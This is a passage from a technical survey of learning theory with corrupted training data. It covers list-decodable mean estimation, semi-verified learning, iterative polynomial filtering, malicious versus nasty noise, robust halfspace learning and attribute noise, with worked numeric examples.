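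Less is known about classes with more than two labels, or with rules that are undefined on some inputs. ERM can fail on these classes even with clean data, and for some of them the one-inclusion graph algorithm is the only known learner. For such classes, it is an open question whether any learner's error goes to zero when an adversary adds correct examples after seeing the sample.

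## Can anything be learned when most of the data is corrupted?

Most of the error floors for adversarial noise reach one half when the adversary controls half of the data. Data from crowdsourcing or faulty sensors can easily be more than half bad. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what a learner can still do when only a fraction α = 1 − η of its data is clean, where α may be far below one half.

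### The one-half barrier

Suppose a learner has to estimate a mean from 1,000 measurements. Half of them cluster around 0 and half around 100, and the two clusters have exactly the same shape. Either the true mean is 0 and the adversary added a copy of the clean data shifted up by 100, or the true mean is 100 and he shifted the copy down by 100. The data is the same in both cases, so any single answer is wrong by at least 50 in one of them. If the adversary puts his copy a million units away, the error is at least 500,000.

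The barrier is at one half because the adversary needs as many fake measurements as clean ones. If 400 measurements were fake and 600 were clean, the learner could choose the larger cluster. Charikar and colleagues proved that when the clean fraction α is at least 0.51, a learner can estimate a distribution's mean to within a constant multiple of σ, provided its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction.

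The argument for the barrier assumes that the learner must give one answer, that it has only the contaminated data, and that the adversary can fabricate a complete second data set. Learning becomes possible again if we drop any one of these assumptions.

### A short list of answers

In the example with two clusters, the learner could report both 0 and 100. This is list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008 for clustering problems. The learner outputs a short list of answers and succeeds if at least one is accurate.

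The length of the list depends on how many convincing data sets the adversary can make. Suppose α is 0.2, so 200 of the 1,000 measurements are clean. If the clean ones lie around 0, the adversary can use the other 800 to build four more clusters of 200, around 100, 200, 300 and 400. Any of the five clusters could be the clean one, so a list that leaves one out will sometimes fail. The learner therefore needs at least five answers, or 1/α. It doesn't need more, because the adversary has too few points for a sixth cluster of 200, and the learner can ignore smaller clusters if it is told that at least 200 measurements are clean.

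Some points in a real cluster lie far from its centre, so a practical rule has to accept clusters that are slightly too small. Suppose the learner repeatedly chooses a ball of a fixed radius that contains at least 180 points and doesn't overlap any ball already chosen, until no such ball remains. It can choose at most five. If the ball around the true mean also contains at least 180 points, it is either on the list or overlaps a chosen ball, whose centre is then at most two radii from the true mean. In general, if the learner accepts clusters that are missing up to a fraction ε of their points, the list has at most 1/((1 − ε)α) entries.

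This works poorly on raw data with many columns. If each of d columns has a standard deviation of σ, a typical point is about σ√d from the mean, which is 100σ when d is 10,000. The balls would have to be at least that large, and an answer could be wrong by a similar amount.

Charikar and colleagues avoid this by clustering estimates of the mean instead of the data points. Their algorithm gives every data point its own estimate. It favours estimates close to their points, but penalises the size of an ellipse that has to contain all the estimates. Fake points can affect the estimates of clean ones only by changing the shape of this ellipse. The algorithm then checks whether each point would fit almost as well if its estimate were replaced by an average over at least αn/2 points, where n is the size of the data set. A clean point usually passes, since there are αn clean points to average over.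 The algorithm reduces the weight of points that fail and recalculates the estimates. Once the estimates settle, it groups nearby ones and repeats the process within each group.

One of the resulting answers is within a constant multiple of

σ √(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean, if n is at least about d/α. For α = 0.2 the square root is about 3.4, however many columns the data has. Fake points that lie far from the clean ones form separate clusters, and those that lie close by can't move the answer very far.

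The same method can separate a mixture of several groups by treating one group as clean data and the others as fake. For k groups of equal size, the group means must be about σ√k apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. Charikar and colleagues point out that the best fast clustering methods of the time needed about the same separation even with little or no bad data.

### A few trusted examples

A small amount of trusted data can be enough to choose a single answer from a list of candidate answers. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model. The learner receives a large untrusted data set, of which a fraction α is clean, and a few examples verified to come from the true distribution.

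Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified examples roughly proportional to log m. Suppose there are five candidates, the true mean and four wrong ones, each at least 20σ from the true mean. To compare two candidates, the learner can project a verified example onto the line that joins them. The example's standard deviation along this line is at most σ, even if the data has thousands of columns, so the example lands closer to the wrong candidate than to the true mean at most 1 per cent of the time. With one verified example, the true mean therefore wins all four comparisons at least 96 per cent of the time. When candidates are closer together, the learner can take a majority vote over several examples. The chance that a vote goes wrong falls exponentially with the number of examples, so choosing among 500 candidates takes only about four times as many examples as choosing among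 five.

Without the untrusted data, the learner would need far more verified points. The average of k verified points is typically about σ√(d/k) from the true mean, where d is the number of columns, so with 10,000 columns it takes 10,000 verified points to bring the error down to σ. With the untrusted data, the learner can narrow the candidates for the mean to a few, and it needs the verified points only to choose among them.

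Choosing between classification rules can take more trusted data, because the rules may agree on most inputs. If two spam filters differ on 1 per cent of messages, a learner needs about 300 trusted messages for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one on which they disagree. The Berkeley group's defence for SpamBayes also relied on trusted mail and missed attacks on messages unlike any in its trusted sample. A semi-verified learner could fail in the same way.

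The two models are closely related. If a learner needs k verified examples, we can run it on many random groups of k untrusted ones and list all the results. For α = 0.2 and k = 3, an average of one group in 125 is entirely clean, so a few hundred results will almost certainly include a good one.

The final answer can't be more accurate than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of earlier semi-verified learners, whose lists contained only rough answers. The paper studies how to produce lists that include a much more accurate answer, and describes the best possible error rate for semi-verified learning as an open question.

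The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues is of little use for classification. They give the example of a linear classifier trained with logistic loss, a standard penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. Their bound on the extra loss is a constant divided by √α, but a classifier that ignores its input has a loss of only 0.69. More specialised methods can do better. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a PAC guarantee for threshold functions when most crowd workers are adversarial and the rest make random mistakes at a limited rate.

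### Fake examples that have to fit a rule

The learner can also give a single answer without any verified labels if the fake data doesn't contradict the clean data too often. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) study an adversary who sees m clean examples and then adds any number of his own, with any inputs and labels, to bring the total to M. The ratio Q = M/m can be far above 2, and is 5 when 20 per cent of the sample is clean. The adversary cannot remove clean examples, although the researchers expect their results would also hold if he could first replace a limited share of them.

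He could still copy every clean example with the opposite label, which would make learning impossible. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the contaminated data fits the concept class. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any rule in the class has on all M examples. The learner's error on clean data is then at most

Q · opt + ε.

The first term is the number of mistakes the best rule makes on the whole data set, divided by the number of clean examples. As with malicious noise, we can show by counting mistakes that empirical risk minimization satisfies this bound when the VC dimension is finite and there are enough clean examples.

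In the example of thresholds on the numbers 1 to 10, suppose the true threshold is 5 and the clean sample contains each number 100 times. The adversary adds 4,000 examples, of which 100 are 5s labelled negative and the rest are 10s labelled positive. Thresholds of 5 and 6 both make 100 mistakes on the 5,000 examples, so opt is 2 per cent and the error is guaranteed to be at most 10 per cent plus ε. A learner that chooses 6 does have an error of 10 per cent. The 3,900 extra 10s don't affect the choice between 5 and 6, because both thresholds label them positive.

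A defender can measure how well a rule fits the data without knowing which examples are fake. If at least a fifth of the data is clean and a rule disagrees with 1 per cent of all the labels, it disagrees with at most 5 per cent of the clean ones. If the rule fits the data poorly, the defender knows that this bound is weak.

Klivans and colleagues proved that for any class that contains some rule and its exact opposite, no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of two in general. For the class of all rules on a finite set of inputs, a learner that gives fixed labels cannot guarantee an error below Q · opt. They left open whether randomized answers could achieve half of Q · opt for some classes.

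### Filtering out suspicious inputs

For many classes, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes takes far too long. A faster method fits a polynomial p of limited degree to the labels y, written as +1 and −1, by minimising the average of |y − p(x)|. The learner then predicts positive wherever the polynomial is above some cutoff. A false label on an ordinary input has a limited effect on this average. An extreme input can change it much more, because x⁴ is 100 million at x = 100, so a single fake example could outweigh thousands of clean ones.

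Klivans and colleagues first remove such inputs with an algorithm they call iterative polynomial filtering. It needs a reference sample of unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as the clean inputs.

1. Take all polynomials up to a certain degree whose average absolute value on the reference sample is very small. Discard every input at which any of them exceeds a fixed large bound.
2. Find the polynomial in this collection with the largest total over the remaining inputs. If the total is at most εm, stop.
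3. Otherwise, find a cutoff such that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds it on at least R times as many of the remaining inputs as one would expect among m clean ones. Remove all of those inputs and go back to step 2.

At most about one in R of the inputs that step 3 removes is clean. Klivans and colleagues set R to 2Q/ε, which is 100 when Q = 5 and ε = 0.1. If 1,000 of 5,000 examples are clean, step 3 could remove all 4,000 that the adversary added and lose at most about 40 clean ones. Step 1 removes a few more clean examples.

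The filter leaves fake examples in place if their inputs look ordinary. The algorithm then fits its polynomial to what remains, so the polynomial has to do well on both the clean inputs and the remaining fake ones.

### Trapping a rule between two polynomials

The guarantee requires every rule f in the concept class to have two low-degree sandwiching polynomials. One is at most f and the other is at least f on every input, and the average gap between them is very small on clean inputs.

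For example, suppose each of 50 words appears in half of all messages, independently of the others. A rule labels a message as spam if it contains both words 1 and 2, or if it contains all of words 3 to 50. This rule lies between two simpler ones. The first labels a message as spam only if it contains both words 1 and 2. The second also labels a message as spam if it contains all of words 3 to 12. Both simpler rules can be written as polynomials of degree at most 12, and they disagree on fewer than one clean message in a thousand.

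An adversary could add hundreds of messages that contain words 3 to 12 but not the rest. The two polynomials are far apart on these messages. But so few clean messages contain all ten words that the filter can remove the whole batch and lose hardly any clean data.

The filter can only control the totals of polynomials, so the proof needs two sandwiching polynomials rather than an ordinary polynomial p that is close to f on average over clean inputs. The difference between f and p is not a polynomial, but the gap between the sandwiching polynomials is, and f always lies between them. If the total gap on the remaining data is small, the lower polynomial must be close to f there, even on the adversary's inputs. The fitted rule therefore makes only slightly more mistakes on the remaining data than the best rule in the class. Dividing by the number of clean examples gives an error bound of Q ·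 opt + ε.

Klivans and colleagues show that ordinary approximating polynomials suffice when the adversary may replace only a limited fraction of the data, but not when he may add as much as he likes. Their counterexample uses monotone rules, for which adding an attribute to an input never changes its label from positive to negative. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no attributes, and the correct rule labels either everything positive or everything negative. The adversary doubles the sample by adding random inputs with the opposite label. Among 2,000 random inputs, it is extremely unlikely that any one has all the attributes of another, so some monotone rule fits all the labels perfectly. Opt is then zero, so the guarantee requires an error of at most ε, but the learner cannot tell which half of the data is fake. Any learner that meets this guarantee needs a number of examples that grows exponentially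 with the number of attributes.

### What the learner has to know

The reference sample is also a kind of trusted data. It needs no labels, but it has to be large, because the number of reference inputs in the proof grows roughly as the number of columns raised to twice the degree of the polynomials. Low-degree polynomials must also rarely take values far above their average size under the distribution. Normal distributions and independent fair coin tosses satisfy this condition. The operator of a spam filter has no such description of ordinary mail, and Klivans and colleagues list finding an algorithm for a broad range of distributions as an open problem.

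The running time can also be enormous. For normally distributed inputs and a rule that divides them with a single flat boundary, the bound is d raised to a power of roughly Q²/ε⁴. With Q = 5 and ε = 0.1, that power is about 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For shallow Boolean circuits, the power grows only with the logarithm of Q/ε, so the running time increases much less as the share of fake data grows.

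Two papers from 2026 build on this work. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* applies new results about sandwiching polynomials to learning when most of the data is corrupted. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* returns to adversaries who replace a limited fraction of the data. It develops a weighted version of the filter that runs separately at each step of an online learning algorithm.

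Klivans and colleagues also ask when fast learning is possible against a monotone adversary, who adds only correctly labelled examples. The answer is unclear because many fast algorithms depend on the distribution of the inputs, which the added examples can still distort.

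## How much corruption can a fast algorithm tolerate?

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) reaches the best error that fixed labels allow, but it may have to check every rule in the class. If a rule can require each of 100 yes-or-no attributes to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, there are 3^100 possible rules. A computer checking a billion rules a second would need more than 10^31 years to try them all. Theorists call an algorithm fast, or efficient, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes, 1/ε and the other relevant quantities.

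Kearns and Li therefore defined, for each class, the highest rate of malicious noise that any learner can tolerate and the highest rate that a fast learner can tolerate. The first rate is of order ε for the classes they studied. The second depends on the class and is unknown for many classes.

### Why false examples slow a learner down

Rules that require certain features to be present and others to be absent are easy to learn from clean data. The learner starts with every possible condition and deletes each one that some positive example violates. A single example falsely labeled positive can ruin this method, because it can violate every condition in the correct rule and cause the learner to delete them all.

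A learner that expects some examples to be false has to decide which to disbelieve. Each condition it keeps rules out some of the negative examples but also misclassifies some of the positive ones. Ruling out the negative examples while misclassifying as few positive ones as possible is a version of set cover, the classic hard problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every item. A greedy method gives a fast approximate answer by repeatedly picking the condition that rules out the most remaining negative examples for each positive example it misclassifies.

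Kearns and Li built a fast learner for these rules from a generalized greedy method. They also proved that if a fast learner that outputs rules of this kind could tolerate close to the best possible noise rate, it would lead to a better approximation for set cover than the greedy method, the best known in 1993. Valiant's earlier learner used only positive examples. Kearns and Li showed that it was the best of that type, but that no learner of that type can tolerate a rate above ε/(n − 1) with n attributes. For 100 attributes and an error of 5 per cent, this is about 0.05 per cent.

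Whether a class is easy to learn depends less on how many rules it contains than on whether the search for the best rule breaks up into small pieces. For example, if the label depends only on how many of the 100 attributes are present, there are 2^101 rules, but ERM can choose the more common label separately for each of the 101 possible counts. Kearns and Li found a fast learner for this class that tolerates the optimal rate.

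When ERM is fast, a fast algorithm can usually reach the lower floors for randomized answers too. Blanc's learners for malicious noise and label-only noise only need to run ERM repeatedly, about 1/ε² times in the label-only case. For nasty noise with a known distribution, it is an open problem whether a learner that is fast whenever ERM is fast can reach the floor of η.

### Repeating until a sample is clean

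Any fast learner for clean data can tolerate a little corruption. If it needs m = 1,000 examples and the control rate is far below 1/m, or 0.1 per cent, its sample probably contains no false examples. Kearns and Li found a general way to raise this rate to order (log m)/m, which is about 0.7 per cent for m = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Blanc and colleagues specify that this method requires the original learner to reach an error of ε/8 at least half the time when given m clean examples.

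The idea is to keep trying until a sample happens to be clean:

1. Run the learner on many separate batches of m examples, and keep all the resulting rules.
2. Test every rule on one more batch, and output the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

At a control rate of 0.69 per cent, a batch of 1,000 examples is entirely clean with probability 0.9931^1,000, or about one in 1,000. The learner succeeds on at least half of the clean batches, so about one run in 2,000 produces a good rule. After 6,000 runs, the chance of at least one good rule is about 95 per cent.

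The test batch is corrupted too, but this does little harm if η is small compared with ε. Apart from sampling error, a rule with error ε/8 disagrees with at most (1 − η)ε/8 + η of the test labels, while a rule with error above ε disagrees with at least (1 − η)ε. The better rule therefore has fewer disagreements as long as η/(1 − η) is below 7ε/8. Because of this condition, the conversion never gives a rate above order ε, even when m is small.

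The logarithm comes from the limit on running time. Doubling the control rate to 1.4 per cent reduces the chance of a clean batch to one in a million. The algorithm then needs many more runs, but it still counts as fast because the number of runs grows as m². At 5 per cent, the chance of a clean batch is about 5 in 10^23.

The number m of clean examples a learner needs usually grows in proportion to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, so a corruption rate of (log m)/m is lower than the optimal rate by a factor of roughly d. To tolerate more corruption, a fast algorithm has to use specific properties of the class or the data.

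### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and predicts positive if the total is above a threshold. Theorists call it a halfspace, because its boundary is a flat surface that cuts the space of inputs in two. On clean data, linear programming finds a suitable boundary quickly. For corrupted data with no information about the distribution of the inputs, Kearns and Li gave a fast algorithm that tolerates malicious noise of order ε/d, where d is now the number of attributes. Progress in this setting has been slow since then.

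Later algorithms assume more about the clean inputs. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, lists the rates they tolerate, all up to constant factors and in some cases further logarithmic ones:

| Assumption about the clean inputs | Year | Tolerated malicious noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1993 | ε/d |
| Uniform on a sphere | 2005 | ε/d^(1/4) |
| Uniform on a sphere | 2009 | ε²/log(d/ε) |
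| Log-concave | 2009 | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
| Log-concave | 2017 | ε |
| Margin γ | 2011 | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Margin γ and log-concave clusters | 2020 | γ |
| Margin γ and log-concave clusters | 2024 | a constant |

A log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution, has a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. The results for a single log-concave distribution also assume that the inputs have mean zero and the same variance in every direction.

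Not every step in the table is an improvement in practice. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) describes the 2009 rate for the sphere as improving the dependence on dimension, but that rate also has ε² where the 2005 rate has ε. At ε = 5 per cent, ignoring constants and any hidden logarithmic factors, the 2009 rate exceeds the 2005 rate only once there are around 100 billion attributes.

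Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long reached the order-ε rate in 2017. Their algorithm starts with a rough boundary and uses only examples in a narrow band around it, where most of the remaining mistakes are. It reduces the influence of outliers in the band, fits a new boundary and repeats with a narrower band. By the last round, the band holds only about a fraction ε of the clean inputs. Since the adversary may have put all his examples there, this method cannot tolerate much more than order ε. Later algorithms reached the same order under nasty noise, first for normally distributed inputs and then for log-concave ones.

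Other researchers assumed a margin instead, meaning that every clean example lies at least γ from the correct boundary when inputs have length at most 1. In 2003, Rocco Servedio used this assumption to tolerate noise of order εγ with a method called smooth boosting. Boosting combines many rules that are each slightly better than guessing, and usually gives more weight to examples that earlier rules got wrong. These are often false examples, so smooth boosting limits the weight of any one example. With d = 10,000, ε = 5 per cent and γ = 0.01, εγ is 0.05 per cent, which is 100 times ε/d.

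### Why one algorithm tolerates a constant rate

Shen's main theorem combines the two assumptions. The clean inputs come from at most 64 equally common log-concave clusters, and every clean example lies at least γ from the boundary. A learner can then reach any error ε at a fixed control rate.

Shen's algorithm first gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted data does not spread too far in any direction. It can do this without knowing which examples are false. It then looks for the classifier w that minimizes the weighted total of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), where x is the example and y is its label, +1 or −1. This loss is zero for examples that w classifies correctly with a margin, y(w·x), of at least 1.

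Suppose the final classifier gets some clean example wrong. Because the inputs are clustered, w gives many other clean examples nearly the same score, so they also have a positive loss. Moving w towards the correct classifier would reduce the loss on each of them at a rate of at least γ. But w minimizes the total loss, so the same move must increase the loss on the false examples at least as fast as it reduces the loss on the clean ones.

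Without weights, one false example can pull up to 1/γ times as hard as a clean one, so Kunal Talwar's 2020 analysis tolerated only a corruption rate of order γ. Shen's weights limit the combined pull of the false examples to a multiple of √η · γ per training example. If η is below a certain constant, that pull is too weak to balance the clean examples, so the mistake could not have happened.

This is consistent with the general limit of ε/(1 + ε). The proof of that limit uses an adversary who hides the label of an input that makes up about a fraction ε of the clean data. In Shen's setting, each cluster makes up at least 1/64 of the data, however small ε is. An adversary with a control rate of 1/65 could add a wrongly labelled copy of a whole cluster. If the clusters lie in sufficiently different directions, a linear classifier can fit either labelling, and no learner can tell which copy is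 genuine. The constant therefore cannot exceed about 1.5 per cent when there are 64 clusters.

The constant in the theorem is far lower: 2^−32, or one example in 4.3 billion. For 100 attributes, 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 340 billion examples, of which about 80 could be false. The margin must also be at least 59 times the largest standard deviation of any cluster, so the clusters are very far from the boundary. Shen made little effort to improve these constants, but he says his approach cannot get close to a rate of one half.

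*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the result to classifiers that use only s of the d attributes. The number of examples its algorithm needs grows with s and the logarithm of d, whereas the number Shen's needs grows with d. Earlier attribute-efficient algorithms tolerated only noise rates of order ε.

### From malicious to nasty noise

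Most of these algorithms were built for malicious noise, and it isn't obvious that they also work against a nasty adversary, who picks the examples he corrupts. For example, if a learner using the repeat-and-test method cuts 6 million examples into 6,000 batches in the order they arrive, a nasty adversary can spoil every batch by corrupting one example in each, which takes a control rate of only 0.1 per cent. Shuffling the data first would leave some batches without false examples, but they would still not be fair samples, because the adversary also chose which clean examples to remove.

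Blanc and colleagues' conversion from malicious to nasty noise solves this problem for learners that work on every input distribution. It keeps the same control rate, and a fast learner stays fast because the random subsampling increases the sample size by only a polynomial factor. Blanc later proved that no general conversion can add less error.

Subsampling makes the learner more likely to fail. On clean data, the usual remedy is to train a rule on each of several batches and test the rules on another. Blanc and colleagues showed that this can fail under nasty noise because the adversary can coordinate changes across all the batches, including the test batch. Their alternative shuffles the data, splits it into k batches and trains a rule on each. For every new input, it picks one of the k rules at random and gives that rule's answer, so its error is the average error of the k rules. They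 proved that the chance of this average being much higher than a single rule's expected error falls exponentially with k.

The (log m)/m rate and the general result for smooth boosting therefore also hold for nasty noise. Smooth boosting turns a learner that barely beats guessing at control rate η into an accurate one that tolerates a control rate of order ηε.

### How a contradiction exposes the malicious adversary

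If the learner is designed for one known distribution, a fast algorithm may tolerate far less nasty noise than malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues proved that for any number r, there is a class that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

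The separation comes from what each adversary can do to a single example. Suppose the sample contains an input x with the correct label 1. A nasty adversary can replace this example with x labelled 0, leaving no sign of the change. A malicious adversary generally can't remove the original example, so it has to add x labelled 0 alongside it. The learner then receives x with both labels. It can't tell which label is correct, but it can infer that at least one of the two examples came from the adversary.

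Blanc and colleagues designed a class in which this knowledge is worth a great deal. A simplified version, with every input equally likely, has two parts:

- The key part contains 2 per cent of the inputs, divided into 10,000 equal blocks. Each rule has its own codeword, a string of 10,000 bits with at most 100 ones, and labels every input in a block with the corresponding bit.
- The other 98 per cent of inputs get their labels from a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the secret key can compute these labels, but without it, no fast algorithm can distinguish them from coin tosses. The secret key depends on the codeword.

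A fast learner that cannot recover the codeword has to guess the labels of 98 per cent of the inputs. Even if it labels every input in the key part correctly, its accuracy is only about 51 per cent.

The nasty adversary relabels every example in the blocks of ones. This changes at most 1 per cent of the key part, or 0.02 per cent of the whole sample. Every block now has the label 0, whichever codeword was correct, so the learner can learn nothing from the key part.

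The malicious adversary can't remove the ones. The learner knows the distribution, so it knows roughly how many clean examples each block should contain. If this number is 100, any label with far fewer than 100 examples in a block must be false. To hide a bit, the adversary has to add about 100 false examples. The learner then sees about 100 examples with each label and marks the bit as unknown.

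In coding theory, an unknown bit is an erasure, and a wrong bit that looks normal is a flip. Erasures are easier to repair. If the adversary erased only the blocks of ones, the gaps would show where the ones were, so he must also erase many blocks of zeros. Blanc and colleagues start with a random code and keep only the codewords with few ones. By their formulas, a code of this size could have roughly 2^100 codewords, and the learner could still narrow them down to a short list with up to about 7 per cent of the bits unknown. To erase more than that, the adversary would have to corrupt at least 0.14 per cent of the sample, seven times what the nasty adversary needed.

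The learner then tests each candidate on the other 98 per cent of inputs, where only the correct secret key fits most of the labels. The codewords are not random enough to serve as secret keys themselves, so the construction uses a function called an extractor to combine each one with a random seed and produce a key that is almost perfectly random. The seed is short enough for the learner to try every possibility.

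A learner with unlimited time wouldn't need the key part, because it could test all 2^100 codewords on the remaining inputs. The nasty adversary's changes would then hardly matter, so the gap between the two rates exists only for fast learners.

The gap also grows very slowly as the ones become rarer. To guarantee a ratio of r, the proof uses a nasty noise rate of 2^(−8r), which is one example in 65,536 for r = 2 but about one in 10^24 for r = 10. The proof can therefore guarantee an arbitrarily large ratio, but only at noise rates so low that no real dataset would contain even one corrupted example.

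A learner that has to work for every distribution can't use the same defence, because it doesn't know how many clean examples to expect in each block. The clean data might contain no examples from the blocks of ones. A malicious adversary could then fill those blocks with false zeros and produce the same sample as the nasty adversary.

### Learners that ignore contradictions

Many learners in effect discard any pair of examples with the same input but opposite labels. Blanc and colleagues call these learners ICE algorithms, for "ignore contradictory examples". They include any algorithm that uses the data only through averages of g(x) · y for some functions g, because the two examples cancel out. ERM is also an ICE algorithm, because every rule gets exactly one of the two examples wrong.

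An ICE algorithm discards contradictory examples, which are the evidence that exposes a malicious adversary. To replace a clean example, he can add a copy with the opposite label, which makes the learner drop both, and then add the example he wants. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 100 of 10,000 clean examples, a control rate of 1 per cent. A malicious adversary can leave an ICE algorithm with the same data, once it has dropped the contradictions, by adding 200 examples to the original 10,000. This is a control rate of 200/10,200, or about 2 per cent.

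If a fast ICE algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η for a known distribution, then some fast algorithm tolerates nasty noise at any rate below about η/2, with almost the same error. The large gap between the two kinds of noise can arise only when the best learner uses contradictions.

Blanc and colleagues also proved that the factor of two is necessary, again assuming that one-way functions exist. Suppose the key part of a similar class contains 3 per cent of the inputs, and its codewords can have any number of ones. A nasty adversary can relabel half of the examples in every block, changing 1.5 per cent of the sample. Each block is then evenly split between the two labels and gives no information. To do the same, a malicious adversary has to match every clean example with a false one, which takes almost 3 per cent of the sample.

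Below that rate, an ICE algorithm can still recover the codeword. For each block, it chooses the bit at random, with a higher probability for the label that has more examples in that block. A majority vote would not work, because the adversary could win most of the blocks by adding slightly more false examples than there are clean ones in those blocks and leaving the others alone. With the random choice, more than half of the bits are likely to be correct, and the code is designed so that this is enough to produce a short list of candidates.

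All of these classes are artificial. Blanc and colleagues don't know whether there is a natural class for which ignoring contradictions is a mistake, or for which classes the gap between malicious and nasty noise is small when the distribution is known. Linear classifiers with log-concave inputs seem to be one such class, since fast algorithms tolerate a noise rate of order ε under both models.

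## What can be learned when the adversary may alter every example a little?

The control rate is the fraction of examples an adversary alters. It isn't useful when he alters all of them slightly, as the attacker did by adding chaff to network traffic, because the rate is then 100 per cent however small the changes are. His budget has to be defined instead as the distance he may move the examples.

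### When the gap closes

Suppose the inputs are numbers and a gap of width 2γ separates the clean classes, so that for some threshold t every negative input is at most t − γ and every positive input is at least t + γ. The adversary may move every training input by up to δ but can't change labels.

If δ is smaller than γ, no input crosses t. The learner can take the midpoint between the largest altered input labeled negative and the smallest labeled positive. Both are within δ of their clean values, so the midpoint is within δ of the clean midpoint, which is at least γ away from every clean input in the sample. The learned threshold therefore makes no mistakes on the clean sample, and its error on new inputs goes to zero as the sample grows. For example, with γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.04, the adversary can alter every example without preventing the learner from finding such a threshold.

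At δ = γ, learning fails. Suppose γ is 0.05, and half of the clean inputs are at each of two points:

| | Negative inputs | Positive inputs |
|---|---|---|
| First case, clean data | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second case, clean data | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Altered data in both cases | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The adversary adds 0.05 to every input in the first case and subtracts 0.05 in the second. The learner sees the same data in both cases, but the correct label at 0.55 differs. A learner that gives 0.55 a fixed label therefore gets half of the clean inputs wrong in one of the two cases, whatever the sample size. A randomized learner can reduce this to a quarter. In the earlier example with 4s, 5s and 6s, the adversary altered only one of the two samples, so he had to move inputs by the width of the whole gap. Here he alters both, so he needs to move each input only half as far.

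Under malicious noise, the error floor rises gradually with the control rate. Here it stays at zero until δ reaches γ and then jumps, because so many clean inputs lie right beside the boundary. Without a gap, the floor is lower but is above zero for any positive δ. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 whose position the learner doesn't know. The adversary can then shift every input by δ in one direction or the other, which hides the threshold well enough that no learner can guarantee an error below δ.

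### Noise in the attributes

Theorists had studied small changes to every example long before this, but the changes were random rather than adversarial. George Shackelford and Dennis Volper proposed the model in 1988. Each input is a list of n yes-or-no attributes, and noise flips some of them. The labels stay correct, and the learner's error is measured on clean inputs. With 100 attributes and a flip rate of 1 per cent, examples contain one flip on average, and about 63 per cent contain at least one.

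Empirical risk minimization (ERM) performs poorly when the adversary can alter every example a little. If a rule requires k attributes to be present, flipping any one of them can make the correct rule disagree with the label. Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues note in *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) that trying every such rule works only for flip rates up to ε/(2k). For ten attributes and a target error ε of 5 per cent, the limit is 0.25 per cent.

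Sally Goldman and Robert Sloan showed in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* (1995) that a better learner can tolerate far more noise if every attribute is flipped at the same rate. Their algorithm learns monomials, which are rules that require some attributes to be present and others absent. It works at any rate below one half, even if the rate is unknown.

A shared flip rate helps because the learner can rank attributes by how often they appear in the noisy positive examples and keep those at the top, without first working out the rate. If an attribute is present in a fraction r of the clean positive examples and the flip rate is p, it appears in a fraction p + (1 − 2p)r of the noisy ones. The attributes the rule requires have r = 1, so they appear most often. At p = 0.2, they appear in 80 per cent of the noisy positive examples, while an attribute with r = 0.5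 appears in 50 per cent.

This ranking fails if each attribute has its own unknown rate. Goldman and Sloan proved that, in that case, no learner can reach error ε if the rates can exceed 2ε. The following example, with two attributes A and B, gives the same limit. In the clean data, each attribute is present half the time, and the two differ on 10 per cent of inputs.

- In the first case, the correct label is A, and noise flips A 10 per cent of the time but never touches B.
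- In the second case, the correct label is B, and noise flips B 10 per cent of the time but never touches A.

Consider two cases in which a learner sees the same data. In both, two attributes, A and B, each match the label 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. In the first case, the label always equals the true value of A, so A's mismatches come from noise and B's are genuine. In the second case, the reverse is true. The two rules, that the label equals A and that it equals B, disagree on 10 per cent of clean inputs, so every learner has an error of at least 5 per cent in at least one of the cases. Knowing the distribution of clean inputs doesn't help, because it is the same in both cases. A learner that knew how often noise flips each attribute could tell the cases apart, and in 1995 Scott Decatur and Rosario Gennaro found fast learners for monomials when these rates are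 known.

Goldman and Sloan call this kind of noise nearly as harmful as malicious noise, whose limit for fixed labels is ε/(1 + ε). Although every flip is random, the unknown flip rates can be as unfavourable as if an adversary had chosen them.

A learner could avoid the problem by returning a list of candidate rules, as in list-decodable learning. Cheraghchi and colleagues studied how long such lists have to be. If the flip rate is 1/k and also above 8ε, rules that require k attributes can need a list whose length grows exponentially with k. Majority votes over half of the attributes can likewise need a list whose length grows exponentially with the total number of attributes. They also found an algorithm for rules with few attributes that works at any flip rates below one half, but it assumes that the clean attributes are independent, at least in small groups. They point out that nobody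 has found a counterpart to the VC dimension, a single number that would determine whether a class is learnable with a short list.

### Which rules survive when the noise is known

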